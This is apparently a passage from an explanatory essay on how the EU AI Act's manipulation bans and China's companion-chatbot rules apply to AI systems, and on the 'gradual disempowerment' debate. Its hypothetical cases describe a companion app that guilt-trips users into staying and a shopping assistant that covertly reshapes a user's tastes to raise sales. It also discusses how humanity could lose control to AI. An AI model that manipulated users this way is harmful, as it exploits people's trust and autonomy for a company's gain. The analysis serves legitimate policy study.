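| Distorted behaviour | Materially distorting behaviour, as an objective or an effect | The same | No, the effect is enough |
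| Impaired decision | Appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Not required | No |
| Different decision | A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Not listed separately | No |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to the person, someone else or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to the person or someone else | No, but it matters whether the company could have foreseen the harm |

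The final ban does not require an intent to distort behaviour, but it does require a form of intent for manipulative techniques. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) points out that the first draft required intent, because it covered only systems that used a technique "in order to" distort behaviour. The final text also covers systems that merely have this effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the draft banned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive ones added. However, the final text bans manipulative techniques only if they are "purposefully" manipulative.

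The Commission reads "purposefully" broadly. It says a system can use manipulative techniques without any human intending it, for instance because its training text contained a lot of manipulation or because manipulative answers won approval during training. It excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the company has taken suitable precautions. This reading can cover even a chatbot that only imitates manipulative writing, which would not meet Carroll and colleagues' condition of intent. "Purposefully" therefore seems to mean little more than "not by accident". *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that the word applies *mens rea*, criminal law's concept of a guilty mind, to a statistical process. A court could avoid some of this difficulty by asking what the training rewarded instead of what the model intended.

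*Recital 29* of the Act's preamble confirms that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm. The standard is closer to negligence. A company is at risk if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and did too little to prevent it, but not if a user becomes depressed because of events in his life that the company could not have known about.

Point (a) compares the person's decision with the one she would have made without the technique, not with one she would have made earlier. Regulators normally consider the average member of the group a system targets, but the Commission lets them look at particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. This would matter for a chatbot that harms only a few users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, because its average user would not be harmed.

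### Where lawful persuasion ends

The Commission describes persuasion as influence that is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge it for themselves. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason. The Commission says manipulation is mostly covert, often exploits a psychological weakness and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. This description combines several of the philosophical accounts. Manipulation need not be covert, since *Recital 29* includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

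One of the Commission's examples is a company that analyses its customers' emotions. This is persuasion if the customers know about it and the company does it to serve them better, but manipulation if the company secretly infers their emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. Consent can also matter, so a language course may use subliminal techniques if its learners know about them and freely agree.

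It is harder to say whether the ban covers political chatbots. The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested mostly made factual claims, some of them false. The Commission would generally not call a system deceptive for occasionally making things up if its provider warns users and builds in safeguards. But this exemption is for systems that are not used in sensitive contexts, and the Commission gives elections as an example of such a context. A campaign that used such a chatbot could therefore be using a deceptive technique. A regulator would still have to show significant harm, and it is not obvious that voting for a different party harms anyone.

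The Commission also accepts some manipulation that benefits people. A therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it. The stated purpose of the bans is to protect both autonomy and well-being, but a system that reduces autonomy does not breach them unless it is also likely to cause significant harm.

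### A companion that makes users feel guilty

Suppose a companion app's character says it will be lonely whenever a user says goodbye. The company tested several farewells on randomly chosen users and kept this one because people stayed 12 minutes longer on average. The app's users include a lonely 40-year-old man and a 13-year-old girl.

In the man's case, a regulator would have to rely on point (a). The technique is easy to establish, because the company chose the message for its effect on people who wanted to leave. The company's experiment is also good evidence that users would otherwise have left sooner. It is less clear that the message impairs the man's ability to make an informed decision, since he knows the time and what he had planned to do. But the Commission says an informed decision also requires understanding how the system may affect one's behaviour, and he may not know that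 the company selected the message to keep him there.

The claim would probably fail for lack of significant harm. Twelve minutes a day adds up to 73 hours a year, but the main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and lost time is not among them. The Commission gives two examples of companion apps. One makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour, which the Commission treats as a significant harm. The other uses human-like design to increase engagement without causing unhealthy attachment, and is outside the ban. The man's case falls between these two examples, and would be stronger if he stopped sleeping properly or gave up his friends.

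Small average effects, such as the slight drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, would not be enough to trigger the ban. The Commission considers how many people a system harms, but says the effect on each individual must still be significant.

The man's loneliness does not bring him under point (b), because the Commission regards loneliness as something anyone may experience, not as a specific social or economic situation. Point (b) covers the girl because of her age. In her case the regulator would not have to show that the message impaired an informed decision, and a harm that might be tolerable for an adult can count as significant for a child. The Commission's examples include a system that simulates human emotions and fosters unhealthy attachment in children. The regulator would still need evidence that the app was likely to harm children like her, for instance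 by making them anxious or keeping them from sleeping.

### An assistant that changes tastes

Suppose a woman spends €100 a month on plain clothes. Her shopping assistant, trained to maximise sales over a whole year, gradually shows her more designer labels. After a year she prefers them and spends €250 a month, while similar customers with an ordinary search tool spend €110. The assistant has always given her accurate prices and descriptions.

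Judging by the comparison group, she is probably buying things she would not otherwise have bought. The regulator would find it harder to identify a banned technique. The Commission says influence can count as subliminal when people are unaware of how it affects their values or opinions, which might describe what happened to her. But most of its examples are stimuli people do not consciously perceive, such as images that flash by too quickly. It also treats personalised recommendations as persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users have some control over it. The regulator's best chance would be to show that the company secretly aimed to change customers' tastes.

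Even then, the claim could fail because the woman's ability to decide seems intact. When she buys a coat, she knows what it costs, what it is made of and what else is available. In the formula for expected utility, her utilities (U) have changed but her probabilities (P) are accurate, and the requirement of an informed decision is mainly about P. The regulator could reply that she did not understand the assistant's effect on her behaviour, as in the case of the companion app.

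Whether the harm is significant depends on her circumstances. She spends €140 a month more than the comparison group, or €1,680 a year. If she can afford this and enjoys the clothes, the extra spending is hard to call a significant harm, and a change of taste is not in itself a harm under either provision. If she falls into debt, the financial harm may be significant. Point (b) might also apply if the assistant took advantage of customers who were already over-indebted, because the Commission says over-indebtedness can count as a specific economic situation.

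EU consumer law might suit her complaint better, since it does not require significant harm. It prohibits unfair, misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't. But a regulator would still have to explain why it was unfair to show her coats that she came to like.

### Distorted behaviour and changed preferences

*Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, by Matija Franklin and co-authors, criticised the draft Act for covering distorted behaviour but not changed preferences. A later paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), proposed definitions of preferences, manipulative techniques, informed decisions and other terms for lawmakers to use.

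The final text meets part of the criticism. It covers more techniques than the draft and no longer requires an aim of distorting behaviour, but neither provision mentions preferences. The Commission's account of impaired decisions goes a little further by including interference with people's opinions and beliefs. The Commission also warns that services that keep children dependent could help shape their values. Changes to opinions, beliefs or values still matter legally only if they lead to behaviour likely to cause significant harm.

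There are good reasons to regulate behaviour, since purchases and messages leave records, while changes in preferences are hard to measure and to judge.

The drawback is that a company may escape point (a) by changing people's preferences slowly. If the shopping assistant had lied about the quality of one coat, the regulator could easily have shown that it impaired an informed decision. Because it changed the woman's taste first, every later purchase looks like a free choice. *Recital 29* says harm may accumulate over time, but it does not say the same of impairment. A court could narrow this gap by assessing her ability to decide over the whole year instead of at each purchase. Point (a) does not clearly rule this out, although the Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

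### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, according to Forsal.pl's *Nawet 35 mln euro kary za AI*, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000.

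Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that nobody had announced any enforcement action under Article 5. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a decided case under point (a) or (b), or of a court testing the Commission's interpretation of either. The Commission's proceedings over addictive design at TikTok and Meta fall under the separate Digital Services Act.

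According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would handle a complaint about ChatGPT, while a national authority would handle one about a small companion app that runs on another company's model. On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act, but they concerned the safety and security of general-purpose models, their training data and copyright. The AI Office has also introduced tools for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

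Two further bans in Article 5 may be easier to enforce. Since 2 December 2026, they have covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider can breach them if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the safeguards are inadequate. An inspector can test this by trying to produce such output, whereas testing the companion app would require finding out how it affects people over months.

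### China's rules on human-like services

China regulates companion chatbots as a type of service, so its rules can apply before anyone proves harm. Five government departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Article 2, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. This definition would cover the companion app but probably not the shopping assistant. Emotional dependence is one of the risks that led to the measures, according to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). The draft of December 2025 would have required providers to warn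 users against excessive use and intervene when they showed signs of addiction, according to LexisNexis' *China issues drafts rules to regulate AI with human-like interaction*. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the final measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and want the measures to consider users' mental state as well. That change could help someone like the lonely man, whom point (b) of the European ban does not cover.

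## Whether whole societies could lose control by degrees

The European ban on manipulation applies only when an AI system distorts somebody's behaviour. A society could lose control of its institutions without any such distortion. Suppose every bank in a country uses software to decide who gets a loan, because the software is cheaper than loan officers and makes fewer mistakes. No bank has tricked anyone, and each bank's decision may have been sensible. But twenty years later, the banks may have no staff who know how to lend without the software, and a parliament that wants to change the lending rules may have to rely on the software to predict the effects.

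### Calling technology a force

The sociologist Jacques Ellul made a sweeping claim of this kind in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used "technique" to mean all the methods people have rationally developed for efficiency, in every field from manufacturing to sport. *The Technological System*, a chapter on his work, explains that he considered technique autonomous because it adds to itself and often operates independently of what anyone wants.

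Competition offers one way to make sense of calling technology a force, even though people take every step. A mill owner can refuse to use a cheaper way to weave, but if his rivals adopt it, he may go bankrupt, and the surviving mills will all use it. Each owner makes a choice, but the outcome hardly depends on who the owners are.

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examines many claims that technology is out of control. Winner finds the idea "patently bizarre" on the surface but thinks it points to a real problem. According to The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he wanted people to ask "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?", that is, whether some requirements constrain an advanced society no matter who holds power. He also described "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have. A school does this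 if it buys a machine that marks multiple-choice tests and then teaches mainly what those tests can measure.

One objection is that this language hides who decides. Winner quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military industry, who wrote that people may be captives, "but only of other men", and thought it more useful to identify the people in charge. In an example from Winner's book, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime, and Winner rejects the excuse.

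The two views are compatible. A manager who replaces her staff with software is responsible for that decision, even if competition would have led most managers to do the same. Whether competition has that effect is an empirical question. If companies that keep their staff do just as well, she had more choice than she claims. Winner also criticises the belief that technology determines history, because it is one reason people "willingly sleepwalk" through changes they could question.

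### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a more specific version of the argument to AI. They describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which requires neither a sudden jump in what AI can do nor an AI system that seeks power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly, and nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
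2. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because these systems cannot run without people's work and cooperation.
3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may pursue it more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
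6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may never recover.

The second step is the most original. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. Companies need workers and pay them wages, then decide what to produce based on what those workers buy. Galbraith argued, in what he called the dependence effect, that companies partly create the wants behind this spending, but even then they had to persuade people to buy. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers unless governments redistributed it.

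Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may differ because it could eventually do almost all cognitive work better or more cheaply. This matters because if companies still needed people for even a few valuable tasks, those people would keep some income and bargaining power. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise for a while and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not refute the hypothesis, which makes it difficult to test early.

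People could become dependent on AI even before it works well. A student who expects software to translate perfectly by the time she graduates may not train as an interpreter, and her university may close the course. Sharma and colleagues also expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are faster, work could drift away from human values wherever the AI has distorted its human partners' judgment. This would link situational disempowerment to gradual disempowerment.

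Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. A belief that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, because ideas have always needed people to spread. If AI systems write, select and even read much of what circulates, harmful ideas may no longer face this limit. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists published their conversations with it, the texts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now easily take on the same personality. But Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that ideas can spread without people.

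States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials can refuse orders. A government would have less reason to listen to its citizens if it collected most of its taxes from AI companies and used machines to police the population. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison but says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries show that a government can provide for its citizens while giving them little say. But Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably partly because it was one before it found the oil.

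### How a remedy can move the problem

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one social system to keep another in check moves the burden between them. For example, if AI takes people's jobs, voters can make the government share out the profits. But people who used to pay taxes would then depend on the government for their income, so it would gain leverage over them just as it came to need them less. Their influence would rest mainly on elections, which companies enriched by AI would have the money and the motive to sway.

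*Position* argues that governments should tax AI soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But it also says that relying on taxes from AI would weaken that incentive. An early tax could still help if the law gave citizens a direct claim to the revenue and made that claim hard for later governments to withdraw.

### Growing richer and deciding less

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

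A simple calculation shows how people can grow richer while losing influence. In an imaginary country with a constant population, people decide on all 100 units of yearly spending. Total spending then grows by 10 per cent a year, mostly because companies run by AI buy from one another, while the spending that people decide on grows by 3 per cent a year. After *t* years, the human share is (1.03 / 1.10)^t:

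| Year | Total spending | Spending decided by people | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 10 | 259 | 134 | 52% |
| 20 | 673 | 181 | 27% |
| 40 | 4,526 | 326 | 7% |

After 40 years, people have more than three times as much to spend, but companies have far less reason to care what they want. How fast people's share of total spending falls depends on how much faster the total grows than their own spending. If total spending grew by only 4 per cent a year, people would still decide on 68 per cent of it by then.

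The same country could also slide into absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI companies might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If land and energy prices rose by 5 per cent a year, they would be seven times as high after 40 years. With incomes only 3.3 times as high, people could afford less than half as much land or energy as before, even if films and legal advice had become almost free.

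The table does not by itself show a loss of control, because people can hand over a decision and keep the power to take it back. Someone who puts her pension in a fund no longer chooses the shares, but she can move her money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The 7 per cent would matter much less if the people in the table could change the companies' goals whenever they wished. But the right to change those goals would give them little control if using it meant a collapse in the supply of food and electricity.

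### Assistants that do as they are told

People could also lose options even if every AI system did what its user wanted. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, define agency as having many future options that lead to well-being and being able to achieve them. A system that aims only to carry out a user's present intentions has no reason to protect options she isn't thinking about. Users with simpler wants may also be easier for it to satisfy. The user's approval is a poor safeguard because the system affects what she intends next.

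The researchers tested the idea on a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. One action always gives 1 point, and the others give 4 points a quarter of the time, 10 points a tenth of the time and 100 points once in a hundred times. All four average 1 point, so there is no reason to prefer any of them. The person chose at random, but a learning program that only watched still ranked some actions first more often than others. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, it ranked the four actions first 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time, because it gave a lot of weight to recent luck.

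In the next simulation, random outside influences pushed the value of each action up or down, and the person usually kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI system that recommended whichever action it judged best and slightly raised that action's value. Each nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influences, but over 10,000 steps the person came to choose one action almost exclusively.

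Some rough arithmetic shows why such small nudges matter. If each random push has size 1 and is equally likely to go up or down, most of them cancel out, and after 10,000 steps they typically add up to about

√10,000 = 100

Nudges of 0.005 that always go the same way add up to

10,000 × 0.005 = 50

which is half as much. The nudges also reinforce themselves, since an action that has gained value is more likely to get the next recommendation. A system that kept its first estimate of the person's values and never updated it caused less narrowing but did not prevent it. The options survived when the researchers put a hard limit on how far the system could move their values.

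Much of the simulation's result follows from its assumptions. Recommendations always make an action more attractive, and the person never gets bored or switches to another assistant. All four actions also remain available, and the person just stops wanting three of them, so this is closer to a preference shift than to a loss of agency as the paper defines it.

Options could disappear if many people had similar assistants. If every assistant in a town recommended the same few restaurants, the others might close, and even people who never used an assistant would have fewer choices. The paper doesn't simulate this kind of loss, but it is the kind that matters most for a whole society.

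As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues want systems to score the effect on future options separately from the user's present wishes. Their basic measure adds up the value of all the goals open to a person. Since a large gain in one goal could then make up for losing the others, they multiply the value of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor, ζ. As written, this fails in the worst case. If an action raises one goal from 5 to 20 and destroys two others that were also worth 5, the new score is

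20 + ζ × 0 + ζ × 0 = 20

which beats the original 15 whatever the value of ζ. A penalty on the amount lost would avoid this.

### Whether people would notice and resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual loss of control treat technology as the driving force and the public as onlookers. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and omit feedback that would slow the process. He expects conflict rather than a smooth decline.

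People act on what they believe is coming. A rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, and a widespread belief that AI will take people's jobs could lead to strikes and new laws long before AI can take them. Workers have resisted machines before, as the Luddites did in English textile towns in 1811 and 1812. People who feel their freedom is being restricted often try to restore it, though Jedlička expects others to grow attached to AI and defend it. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI in different ways, so he doubts Kulveit and colleagues' warning that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to approaching advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

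He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict in the original paper, but they do not treat the outcome as inevitable. They propose compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and better democratic processes, and say that people can still intervene. They doubt that noticing the problem would be enough. Rules that limit AI cost money, so companies have a reason to evade them and countries have a reason not to adopt them. If only some countries limited AI, the strongest economies might be those whose citizens had the least influence. They therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

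The disagreement is partly about timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a government that needs soldiers cannot ignore a mutiny. If AI removes that need, resistance will work much better early than late. The history is not very reassuring, since Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could hold for a long time before sudden unrest, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order. His criticism gives reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflicts he predicts.

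Predictions about AI could affect whether they come true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who argue that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences. A minister who thinks AI will inevitably replace translators may stop funding their training, while one who takes the same prediction as a warning may protect that training.

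### Ownership, votes and competition

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses giving AI agents a legal form called the "A-corp", responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the profits. Pensioners offer some support for this, since in many democracies they have a great deal of influence because they vote, even though they no longer work. But pensioners have allies among workers, whom the economy still needs and who want good pensions when they retire. If nobody worked, there would be no such allies.

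Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. If politicians relied on AI to propose, write and explain laws, voters could replace the politicians without changing much. This would depend on how politicians used the advice. A minister who can compare several systems and has staff who understand the subject is in a stronger position than one who can only accept or reject a draft.

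Owning the companies that run on AI might protect people even if they had no work. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that ownership is not enough when an economy changes quickly, since English landowners were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect because the landowners mostly owned land rather than the new factories, whereas an investor today can buy shares in almost every large company and benefit from the growth of those that succeed. The landowners also lost power to other people, and ownership would fail more completely if AI systems effectively owned themselves, as Kulveit and colleagues think some might, or if shareholders could no longer understand or overrule what their companies did. Ownership would also do little for people who own no shares.

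Competition among AI services would give users some protection. A user whose assistant kept steering her towards the same few choices could switch to another, and a society that relied on ten rival systems would be less exposed to the faults of any one. But competition is also the main reason Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand decisions to AI. An airline might be able to choose among five fare-setting systems and still be unable to afford staff to check them. Competition therefore protects people best when they can recognise what they are losing and are willing to pay to keep it.

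### What would count as evidence

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI. For politics, they suggest tracking how complicated laws become and whether democratic procedures still affect political outcomes.

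None of these would settle the matter alone. Labour's share of income can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and people may choose a song written by AI because they like it. The hypothesis would gain much more support if governments became less responsive to voters as they depended less on human work, and if this happened most where AI had replaced the most people. It would lose support if AI did a large part of a country's work for many years while its government remained as responsive as before. If a country took AI out of its benefits offices and the offices kept running, that would show its people had delegated the work without losing control of it.

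By late 2026, researchers had observations on parts of the hypothesis. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose during 2025, but people still usually set the direction. The second *International AI Safety Report* still described society-wide effects as speculative.

The evidence that people notice and respond is clearer. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to poison AI training data, and union action by American screenwriters over the use of AI, though he says current protests are too small to halt AI's spread. The European ban on manipulative AI and China's rules on companion chatbots show that governments can still act too. But these responses came while companies and governments depended heavily on people, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if that dependence ended.
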